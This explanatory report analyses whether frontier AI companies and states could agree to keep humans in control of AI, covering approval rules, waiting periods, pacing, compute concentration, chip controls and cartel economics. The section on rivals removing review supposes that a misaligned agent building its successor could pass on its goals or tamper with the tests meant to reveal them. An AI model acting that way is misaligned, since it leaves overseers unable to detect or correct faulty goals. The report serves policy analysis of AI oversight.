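# Number of frontier actors and the feasibility of coordinating to keep human control over AI

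## What would an agreement to keep humans in control require?

Human control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people with enough knowledge, time and authority can direct, correct or stop what an AI system does. The companies that build the most capable systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have begun to loosen that control internally. They run large numbers of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks such as writing software or testing a model, and their staff check only a small part of what the agents do. Armed forces also face a choice about how much control to keep over systems that pick targets. Frontier actors are the companies able to build AI at or near the most capable level and the states that govern those companies, chiefly the United States and China in 2026. Because there are few frontier actors, some people hope that they could agree to keep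 humans in control.

The most familiar safeguard is a human in the loop, which means a person must approve a given kind of action before an AI system can take it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts this with a human "on" the loop, who monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a human "over" the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Approving each action gives the strongest control but is the slowest. Human control is broader than any of these arrangements. A manager may have it without approving individual actions if she has what *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says accountable delegation requires: information, competence, resources, and the authority to revise or end the arrangement. Approving every action does not guarantee control either. Officers in one conflict approved an AI system's targets in as little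 as twenty seconds, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026).

### Why rivals remove human review

An organisation's automation level is the share of its work or decisions that AI carries out without a person directing each step. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from Apollo Research, uses a scale that grades tasks in six steps from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "AI collaborates" step, agents do large pieces of a task under close direction and people make the decisions in between. At the "AI leads" step, agents complete most of the task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. Anthropic estimates that AI led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

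The work in question is automated AI research, in which AI systems design, train and test new AI systems. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) propose that a company has automated most of its research and engineering once doing without AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. When AI systems build better successors, which in turn build better ones, the process is called recursive self-improvement, a term people in the field use loosely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reserves the term for a system that designs its own successor with full autonomy, and the company wrote that it had not reached that point. Three months later its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across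 the industry. If an agreement used the term without defining it, the parties could disagree about whether the agreement had come into force.

As AI speeds up the rest of the work, human review takes up a larger share of the total time, so there is more to gain by cutting it. Suppose a new model takes 100 weeks of work, done one task after another, with 90 weeks of tasks that AI can take over and 10 of human review. Halving the review saves 5% of the time. If AI then does its 90 weeks of work in three, the whole job takes 13 weeks, and halving the review cuts that to eight, a saving of 38%. The proportion of time saved has grown more than sevenfold, even though the review takes no longer than before. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the steps that haven't been sped up limit the speed of the whole job. Anthropic already describes human code review as a new bottleneck, and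 Pistillo and colleagues cite the company's finding that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A state faces the same problem when its weapons can respond faster than an officer can authorise them.

Removing review is also dangerous for the company that does it. AI companies cannot yet reliably make a model pursue the goals they intend. An agent with the wrong goals, working unsupervised on its successor, could pass those goals on or tamper with the tests meant to reveal them, and Pistillo and colleagues argue that the fault could then grow from one generation to the next. So a company may well prefer everyone keeping review to nobody keeping it, but its greatest fear is being the only one that does. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies, describes this pressure and asks the US government to support tools for slowing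 down together.

The difficulty of reaching an agreement depends on what a company would do if it were sure that its rivals were keeping review. It might be content to do the same, and then it needs little more than reassurance. Or it might try to get ahead by defecting, which means breaking an agreement, openly or in secret, while others keep it. Such a company needs a reason to fear the consequences. Anthropic has placed itself in the first group, saying it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. But the same document calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", since whoever carries on while others pause could inherit the lead. No company can read another's intentions, so even a group of willing companies would need verification, a way for each to establish whether the others are complying.

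### Three kinds of agreement

Proposals to "keep humans in control" cover at least three different bargains: approval agreements, limits on automated research, and pacing agreements.

An approval agreement reserves certain actions for people. For states, a clause might provide that no AI system may launch a weapon until an authorised officer has approved that particular launch. For companies, the agreement would list decisions that no AI agent may take. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that these could include starting a costly training run, scaling up experiments, deploying a model inside or outside the company, and weakening the oversight of agents. They found that companies had not made clear which decisions they would reserve for people however capable the agents became. Anthropic was considering such a requirement but had not said what it would cover.

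An agreement that reserves a list of decisions for humans protects human control directly and leaves the parties free to automate everything else. But that automation can weaken human control over the reserved decisions. A person who approves a training run may be choosing among options that agents drew up, based on experiments that agents designed and summaries that agents wrote. Human approval provides less control as more of the work leading up to a decision is automated.

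A limit on automated research would apply earlier in that chain. The best-known version is a red line that a group of international scientists proposed in 2024. It would bar AI systems from improving themselves or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues point out that nobody had settled what would count as meaningful approval. For example, if an engineer asks a model to rewrite a thousand lines of training code and reads none of them, the model arguably has both approval and assistance.

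A waiting period is easier to state exactly. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter article *AI*, adds that the company may still use the model for safety and security work during those days, and that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. An agreement could likewise bar all parties from using a frontier-advancing model for research into more capable ones until a fixed number of days after its training ends.

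The effect of such a clause depends on how long each generation takes to build. If that takes six months, a 14-day wait adds about 8%. If automation cut it to two weeks, the same wait would double the length of the cycle. However fast the agents work, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. A 14-day wait would therefore cause little delay now and constrain developers most in the situation that people most fear, which makes it attractive to sign early. The clause also has two weaknesses. A developer could improve its models in steps too small to count as an advance, so the parties would need a common measure of capability. And because of the exemption for safety work, compliance depends on the purpose of the research, so two teams could use the same model on the same machines and only one of them be in breach.

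Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development. Amodei describes it as making sure that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), lists pacing as one principle for legislation and speed limits on recursive self-improvement as another. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes his wording of the pacing rule, which would block "the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security had improved to match. In an agreement between rivals, this rule would bar each party from training or deploying a model above a stated capability until the model had passed stated safety tests. Anthropic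 notes that the parties to a full pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, and a threshold rule would need much the same terms.

Pacing protects human control only indirectly, by giving people more time. A company could respect every capability threshold and still let agents make all its decisions, because the rule covers only how capable the models are, not who is in charge of them. Safety measures and government institutions lag behind fast-moving capabilities, a delay that Clymer and colleagues call "adaptation lag." A slower pace would shorten it if people used the time well. Amodei accepts that the benefit depends on how the time is used. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He believes today's models can, and that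 studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei attributes the acceleration of 2026 mainly to AI's growing role in building its successors. If he is right, restricting automated research would also slow the whole field. Limiting the pace of progress, however, would not restrict automated research, because parties could advance slowly while AI agents ran the entire process.

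### Four conditions

Any bargain among the frontier actors would have to meet four conditions to last. The parties must be few enough to reach terms and watch one another, they must be able to detect breaches, their response must ensure that no party gains from a breach, and outsiders must not be able to overtake them.

Anthropic holds that a meaningful slowdown would require multiple well-resourced laboratories, in multiple countries, to agree to stop under the same conditions. Each added party is another that may refuse, and a single refusal can be enough to prevent the slowdown. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*) that a slowdown was "literally impossible" because Elon Musk would never slow down. This is a guess about Musk's character and does not show that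 no terms or penalties could move a holdout, but it does show why having only a few parties does not guarantee agreement. Clymer and colleagues expect the number of frontier actors to change over time, and see slowing the spread of advanced systems as a way to establish safety practices before more actors reach the frontier and coordination gets harder.

Detection is a lower standard than proof of compliance, since it requires only a serious risk that cheating will be discovered by the other parties. Even this is difficult for AI, as Anthropic argues, because developers can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo, and because the chips and data involved have many innocent uses. Breaches of the three bargains would also leave different traces. A very large training run needs a great deal of hardware and electricity, whereas leaving a person out of an approval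 step may leave no physical trace.

Detection deters a breach only if a penalty follows. On average, a party gains by breaking the agreement when the benefit is greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the others would catch only one breach in four, the penalty has to be more than four times the benefit. For AI the benefit could be very large, since Pistillo and colleagues report that companies themselves expect an early advantage may compound into a durable lead. The penalty must also arrive before that happens, because a party far enough ahead may no longer care what the others do. A government can order a company under its jurisdiction to stop. Between states, the most readily available response is for the others to drop their own restraint, which removes the violator's advantage but also ends the agreement.

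The conditions about outsiders and numbers conflict. A pact of three developers is easier to negotiate than a pact of ten, but it leaves the other seven free to carry on, and Anthropic warns that a slowdown which lets the least cautious actors catch up could leave everyone less safe. This risk is greater for a pacing agreement, because a developer outside it gains on the parties every month they hold back. A state outside an approval agreement on weapons may become more dangerous to its neighbours, but leaving its officers out of a launch decision does not in itself give it the lead in AI.

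## How many actors are at the frontier, and how easily can another join?

In November 2026 three companies, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, had the highest-scoring AI models. *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) reports the 8 November standings on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 60 points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 59 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came third. Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places on the research institute Epoch AI's own capability index in mid-November, according to its *Our latest work*. Parekh compared those two companies on money as well as model scores, and calls the frontier a two-horse race.

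The companies rank differently by user preference. On Arena, a site where users vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them, Meta's Muse Wonder was third in early November and GPT-6 Astra was 36th.

The leading group also changes quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six companies with a model above 50 points in mid-July, up from two in early June. The newcomers included SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX (formerly the separate company xAI), and Moonshot AI, a Chinese company whose Kimi K3 ranked third overall. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led its index for roughly a year from March 2023, but that no later model had kept the lead for much more than three months.

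An agreement that listed its members by name could therefore be out of date within months. It could instead cover any developer whose training runs exceed a stated amount of compute, but a fixed threshold would cover more and more models over time. In February 2025, xAI's Grok-3 became the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. If the number of such models keeps growing at the same pace, it will reach about 30 in early 2027 and pass 200 by 2030, so the parties would have to keep raising the threshold or monitor many more models.

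The count rises if it includes developers within a year of the best. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The wider count therefore includes Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models in November with 46 points. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi, also Chinese, are less clear cases because their models scored between 30 and 33 points, about half the overall leader's score. Alibaba and ByteDance also train flagship models. The total is between six and eleven, but it doesn't measure the gaps between developers, which could be weeks or years.

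Only two countries host these companies. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for keeping the United States ahead, describes China as the only other country with well-resourced laboratories trying to reach the frontier. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, but the rankings support its claim.

| Group | Count in late 2026 | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the top-scoring models | 2 or 3 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
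| Developers with the most compute | 5 | Those three, Meta, SpaceXAI |
| Developers within about a year of the best | 6 to 11 | Those five, Moonshot, and perhaps DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, Alibaba, ByteDance |
| States that host them | 2 | United States, China |
| Main designers of AI chips outside China | 4 | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD |
| Main manufacturer of the most advanced AI chips | 1 | TSMC (Taiwan) |
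| Makers of the most advanced lithography machines | 1 | ASML (Netherlands) |

Investors define the frontier in yet another way. *Ranking the AI Giants* (Rolfes, 2026) picks a "Frontier Five" of private companies that includes the data company Databricks and leaves out Google and Meta. A claim that "five companies" could coordinate to keep human control over AI is therefore unclear unless it names them.

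### Who has the computing power

Developers use compute to run experiments, train models and run finished models for customers. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) that would provide the same processing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind's at 1.6 million, Anthropic's at 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory's at 1.0 million and SpaceXAI's at 0.6 million. Some of these estimates are quite uncertain. DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Epoch AI is unsure how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and its other businesses.

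The five together had about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number in operation worldwide at around 16 million, so more than half of the world's AI compute was used for other things, such as ranking social media posts or running smaller companies' models. A new developer with enough money could get some of it.

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A newcomer can rent chips as they do, so Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have a say in who reaches the frontier even though none of them is a leading developer.

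The spare capacity may not last. OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute each year while the world total triples, and Anthropic is probably growing even faster. In an Epoch AI example, two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total. They have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. A newcomer would then have to outbid them for the rest.

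### What it costs to reach the frontier

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to show that the most expensive training run on record by July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. The true maximum may be higher, because companies disclose little about their latest runs. Epoch AI had earlier projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

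The final training run is a small part of the cost, however. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of it paid for the final training runs of the models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments, data generation and other research. Spending has grown a great deal since. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for all of 2026. Those figures include the cost of serving customers, which a newcomer without customers does not have to pay.

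Borrowing makes such costs less of a barrier than they seem. A data centre that draws one gigawatt costs about $38 billion up front, yet Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annual sales were running at under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how outsiders then lent nearly the whole amount. In the largest deal, a company set up for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go to the lenders. If the payments stop, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of the loss. Lenders charge 5.75% interest on the largest of the portions Broadcom protects and 8.5% on the unprotected portion, which is also repaid last.

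Google gives a similar guarantee on the rent for Anthropic's data centres. Google is one of Anthropic's closest competitors, but it is helping to pay for Anthropic's expansion because it also profits from selling chips and cloud services. A newcomer would probably need a similar backer, and would have to find one without having Anthropic's revenue.

A new frontier developer would need a large supply of electricity, which money alone does not guarantee. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, enough to power roughly 1.5 million American homes. Sites that already have permits and a large grid connection are scarce, and Anthropic's partners are developing five sites at once to avoid waiting for any single one.

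Skilled staff are another large expense, accounting for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing the models in Epoch AI's earlier study, compared with 2% to 6% for energy. But a company can hire its rivals' researchers, who bring much of what they have learned. Meta did this on a large scale in 2025, offering top researchers enormous pay packages. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reports that Meta and SpaceX had both rejoined the leading group by August 2026.

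Followers also save money by copying. If most of a leader's spending goes on finding out what works, a company that learns the answer can skip many of the failed experiments. It may also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking cost $4.6 million to train, according to a CNBC report quoted by Willison (2025), but CNBC could not verify the figure. If it covers only the final training run, as such figures usually do, it leaves out whatever Moonshot spent before that run.

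State money also helps Chinese companies. According to Anthropic, Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. Chinese companies need the help more than their American rivals do, because the six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Three companies that tried

Musk founded xAI in 2023. The company announced two funding rounds of $6 billion each in 2024, raised more later, and built Colossus, a group of very large data centres in Memphis. In August 2026, three years after its founding, its Grok 4.6 scored essentially even with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. By then xAI had merged into SpaceX and was renting an entire data centre to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, so it evidently did not find it worthwhile to keep all its chips for building its own frontier models.

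Moonshot, also founded in 2023, got close to the frontier with far less money. It raised more than $1 billion in early 2024 in a round led by Alibaba. In July 2026 its Kimi K3 scored three points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis index. In November its newer model was 14 points behind and scored lower than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis had probably made its tests harder in between, so it's difficult to tell how much further behind Moonshot fell.

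Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with a plan to build superintelligence before selling any product. The company raised $1 billion that year and reportedly $2 billion more in 2025. Rolfes profiled it in March 2026 as "the pure research bet". A company that works this way could come close to the frontier, or fail completely, without appearing in any public ranking.

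Two of the three reached or nearly reached the leading group, so newcomers can clearly still join the frontier. But these three are among the best-funded newcomers, and their record is no guide to an ordinary start-up's chances.

### Could control of chips keep newcomers out?

Every developer needs advanced chips, and very few companies can make them. TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips with machines from ASML, which print the finest circuits using extreme ultraviolet light. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. A government with authority over one of these steps can deny chips to a new entrant without any AI developer's agreement. The United States already uses export controls to deny the best chips to Chinese companies, and it and its allies restrict exports to China of the machines used to make them.

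China's own production shows how hard it is to work around such a limit. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their total processing power would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Memory is the tightest constraint. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. As memory becomes easier to get, the chips' weakness will matter more, and Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

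It is still possible to train a strong model on Chinese chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is only 7% of what SpaceX has at its largest site, but nearly four-fifths of all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2023, nine months after it released GPT-4. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. Because developers keep finding ways to train a given model with less compute, a chip shortage delays entrants more than it excludes them.

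Chips are also smuggled into China. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers there. Renting chips is simpler still, because US export law covers their sale but not their use from abroad. Anthropic cites press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The US government could also relax its limit on sales. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

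Developers could also evade controls by splitting a training run across many small sites. *Summary*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of advanced AI, warns that cheats will do this if inspectors monitor only large data centres. It recommends tracking chips more than data centres, partly because so few companies supply chips. Splitting a run would not give an entrant more chips, but it would let the entrant combine chips bought or rented in small lots. Manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which leaves plenty to collect. A limit on new sales would take years to have much effect unless the owners of existing chips also refused to rent them to new developers.

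For now, limiting entry would go against the commercial interest of computing suppliers. Broadcom and two investment firms plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for frontier developers through 2028. Governments would therefore have to impose any limit, and critics would say that it protected the incumbents.

### Which actors each agreement would need

An approval agreement between companies could start with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. If it reserved only a few rare decisions for people, such as starting a costly training run, it would take the signatories little time, and Meta or SpaceXAI would gain little by staying out. The more decisions it reserved, the more necessary it would be for those two to join. An agreement on weapons needs the states whose forces might use such weapons against one another. This includes states that host no frontier developer, because an armed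 force can buy an AI system or download an open-weight model.

A limit on automated research would have to include all five developers with the most compute. AI agents need chips to run and to carry out experiments, so a company with a slightly weaker model and a million chips could overtake a leader that had agreed to hold back. The limit would also have to address customers' use of the models, because a company could automate its research with agents that somebody else built. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories already use American models to speed up their research. The signatories could restrict that use of their models, but they could not take back open weights that people had already downloaded.

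Pacing needs the most parties, because it fails if any developer outside the agreement can pass the capability threshold while the others wait. It would have to include the five American developers and at least Moonshot, and the other Chinese companies would have to join as they approach the threshold. The American and Chinese governments could bind all of these companies by law. Only the two governments would then have to negotiate, but the agreement would still require monitoring six to eleven companies.

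The newsletter article *America First* suggests that a pacing agreement might not even need China's signature. If Chinese developers advance mainly by distilling American models, slowing American development would slow everyone. The article calls this speculation, since nobody has measured how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from American ones. It also acknowledges that Chinese laboratories invented several techniques that American ones now use. The shortage of chips gives the idea some support, because it would make it harder for Chinese developers to race ahead even if they didn't need to copy. But an agreement that relied on that shortage would be only as strong as the export controls, which the companies it restrained would have no say over.

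## Does a smaller number of parties make an agreement easier to keep?

Economists have studied this question mostly through cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high instead of competing. Cartels are usually illegal, so no court will enforce the agreement, and any member could earn more by secretly undercutting the others. Frontier actors would be in a similar position if nobody could force them to keep their word. In theory, such an agreement is easier to keep with fewer parties, but slow detection of cheating can cancel that advantage. If a party can gain a lasting lead by cheating, reducing the number of parties won't be enough to sustain the agreement.

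### The condition for keeping an agreement

Suppose the parties interact repeatedly, in periods of equal length. Each earns c per period while everyone complies. A party that cheats earns a larger amount, d, until the others find out, which takes T periods. The agreement then collapses, and the cheater earns p in every later period. The weight a party gives to the next period compared with the present one is δ (delta), which is between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 100 is worth 90 if it comes one period later and 81 if it comes two periods later.

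Complying for ever is worth c/(1 − δ). Cheating brings d for T periods and p from then on, which is worth [d(1 − δ^T) + pδ^T]/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

δ^T ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

The top of the fraction is the extra amount a cheating party earns per period before the others notice, and the bottom is how much its earnings fall once they do.

In the textbook cartel, n identical firms sell the same product and share the profit equally. A firm that slightly undercuts the others wins every customer and earns n times its usual share, so d = nc. After the cartel collapses, competition drives profits to zero, so p = 0. The condition becomes δ^T ≥ (n − 1)/n. *Explicit vs. tacit collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) derives the version in which detection takes one period. Each extra firm makes the agreement harder to keep because it shrinks every firm's share of the joint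 profit, while a firm that cheats still gains the whole market.

| Number of parties | Lowest δ if detection takes 1 period | Lowest δ if it takes 4 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Cutting an agreement from six parties to two does not make it easier to keep if the two need four periods to detect a breach and the six need only one. The two must then be slightly more patient than the six.

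Under the same condition, if a party discounts the future at a rate r per year, the agreement holds only if cheating is detected within ln(n/(n − 1))/r years. At 20% a year, two parties have about three and a half years to detect cheating, and six have about eleven months. A company that expects the race to be over in about a year might discount at 100%, which would shorten the deadlines to about eight months for two parties and two months for six. Faster AI progress would therefore leave inspectors less time, even if cheating became no harder to detect.

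### A cheat who wins a lasting lead

In the textbook cartel model, a cheater is assumed to end up worse off than if it had complied. Suppose the payoff per period is 10 for complying and 15 for undetected cheating, and the others catch a cheater after one period. If the cheater's payoff after the agreement collapses is 2 per period, a discount factor δ of about 0.38 is enough to deter cheating. If that payoff is 8, the threshold rises to 0.71, and if it is 10, the threshold reaches 1. In general, no δ below 1 is enough once the payoff after collapse (p) is at least as large as the payoff from complying (c). Reducing the number of parties does not help in that case, and faster detection helps only if it stops the cheater from gaining a lead.

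The lead does not have to be certain. If success would bring 50 per period and failure 2, a one-in-six chance of success gives an average payoff of 10 per period after the collapse.

The central dispute about AI agreements is how large p would be. A price cutter's advantage disappears once its rivals cut their prices too, but an AI developer might use a head start to build AI that does better research, and so extend its lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* quotes Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Gao concluded that developers must coordinate to survive. But if he is right about the speed, a developer that secretly continued development for a few months might never face retaliation from its rivals.

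Others doubt that coordination is so hard. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, notes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say AI poses a huge and imminent risk. She asks what would stop four such powerful people from arranging a mutual pause, working out how to police it and bringing in China's leader. People who expect a race to end in disaster should expect to gain little from winning it. If the risk makes even undetected cheating worth less than complying, no one is tempted to cheat and the condition holds for any δ. Recent leads in the model rankings have also been short, which may further limit the gain from cheating.

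That record is weak evidence about the future, because people still did most of the research behind those models. Grace's argument also has a gap, because an executive can think the race is dangerous and still think winning it is safer than letting a rival win. Nobody has measured p, and an agreement depends on what the parties believe about it, so a developer that expects a lasting lead has the same reason to cheat whether or not it is right.

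### Laboratory markets

Experiments can vary the number of firms while holding everything else fixed. In *Two are few and four are many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) studied markets of two to five firms in which players chose how much to produce. When players could not talk, pairs held back production more successfully than groups of four. More practice may not close the gap, since in markets that Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran for 1,200 periods, pairs gradually learned to collude but no group of four did so permanently. Most of this evidence comes from students. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* describes one study in which pairs colluded more often than groups of three, but the difference was not significant among managers.

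Fonseca and Normann tested what happens when the firms can talk. Their 168 students ran firms in markets of two, four, six or eight. In each period every firm chose a price from 0 to 100, and the cheapest firm served all 300 simulated customers at no cost to itself. In the main experiment the students first played without chat, then with one minute of typed chat before each decision. Each phase lasted at least 20 periods, and from then on each period had a five-in-six chance of being followed by another.

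| Firms in the market | Average price without chat | Average price with chat | Average length of agreements at the top price, in periods | Chance of returning to the top price after a period below 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 10.8 | 19% |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 16.0 | 9% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 4.3 | 4% |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 3.6 | 1% |

Prices fell as the number of firms rose, whether or not the firms could chat. Larger groups were also much worse at repairing an agreement that had broken down. But communication made more difference than the number of firms, and eight firms that could talk kept prices slightly higher than two that could not. Communication also kept prices higher after it ended. In separate markets of four firms, the average price after the firms lost the chat was 67.0, compared with 6.0 for groups that had never talked.

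These results fit the repeated-game condition only loosely. If players treated the five-in-six chance of another period (about 0.83) as their δ, four firms, whose threshold is 0.75, should have been able to collude without chat, but they almost always failed. Eight firms need 0.875 and should have failed even with chat, yet many of them kept prices high. The condition describes when people have reason to keep an agreement, but they may still need to talk to find one and trust it.

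Agreements were easier to keep in the laboratory than they would be in AI. Every player saw all the prices at the end of each period, so cheating was obvious at once, and no cheat could gain a lasting advantage. The figures are also rough, because there were only six markets of each size. When chat was allowed, prices differed significantly only between two-player and eight-player markets.

### How long real cartels last

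Real cartels last longer than the theory of cheating might suggest. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990, and found that they lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7. An earlier survey, *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), covered many older cartels and put the average at about five years, though many collapsed within one. If Amodei is right about the value of an extra year or two, an agreement that lasted as long as an ordinary cartel could be worth having.

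The 81 cartels had between two and 35 members, with an average of 7.4. The number of members had no measurable effect on how likely a cartel was to break up. Among some older American cartels, 64% of those with more than ten members lasted at least six years, compared with 52% of the smaller ones.

The cartel records do not overturn the laboratory results, because they cover mainly the cartels that authorities caught. Two firms may be able to keep prices high without ever meeting, which leaves no cartel to prosecute. *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) found in experiments that pairs collude more easily than larger groups when the firms cannot talk. The large cartels in the records may also be unusual, as many relied on a trade association to organise their members. Even so, they show that a large group can stay together if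 it has an organisation to run the agreement.

Secret cheating ended surprisingly few cartels. Antitrust authorities stepped in at the end of almost four-fifths of the 81, though sometimes a member had turned the others in because the cartel was no longer profitable. Cheating was the main cause in only six, which had lasted 7.7 years on average. In 19 industries that historians had studied closely, cheating ended less than a tenth of the cartels, disputes over terms about a quarter, and newcomers just over a third. The makers of vitamin B6, for instance, gave up their cartel after Chinese producers raised their share of the world market from 3% to 48% in two years.

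Members kept one another from cheating mainly by sharing information. Four-fifths of the 81 cartels exchanged figures on sales, production or prices. Some European cartels sent theirs to Fides, a Zurich company that combined them and returned only the totals, so members could follow the market without showing competitors their own figures. A third of the cartels also agreed in advance on how to compensate members whose sales fell short. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer well over its quota at the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the others. Cartels with such a scheme were less likely to break up. About a fifth of the cartels actually punished members, and these were more likely to break up, probably because punishment was often a sign of deeper disagreement.

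There is some evidence that patience matters, as the condition predicts. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015), a study of more than 500 American cartels, found that breakups were more common when real interest rates were high and future profits were therefore worth less. Market interest rates had no clear effect on the international cartels, but these were more likely to break up when a member earned too little to cover its interest payments. AI developers that borrow heavily to build data centres could come under the same pressure if their revenue fell short of expectations.

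### When a breach looks like bad luck

The condition above assumes that the parties eventually learn for certain who cheated. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members never do. Each firm sees the market price but not how much its rivals produce, so a low price could mean that somebody cheated or that customers bought less than usual. The firms cooperate as long as the price stays above an agreed level. If it drops below, they compete for several periods and then start cooperating again. The threat of a price war deters the firms from cheating, but price wars still break out whenever weak demand pushes the price below the agreed level.

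An AI agreement could suffer from false alarms of this kind. A sudden jump in the abilities of a rival's models might come from forbidden automation or from a person's clever idea. Suppose each innocent party has a 2% chance per quarter of looking guilty. Two parties would then face a false alarm about once every six years, and six parties about once every two. If every alarm suspended the agreement, the larger group would spend much more time with no agreement in force.

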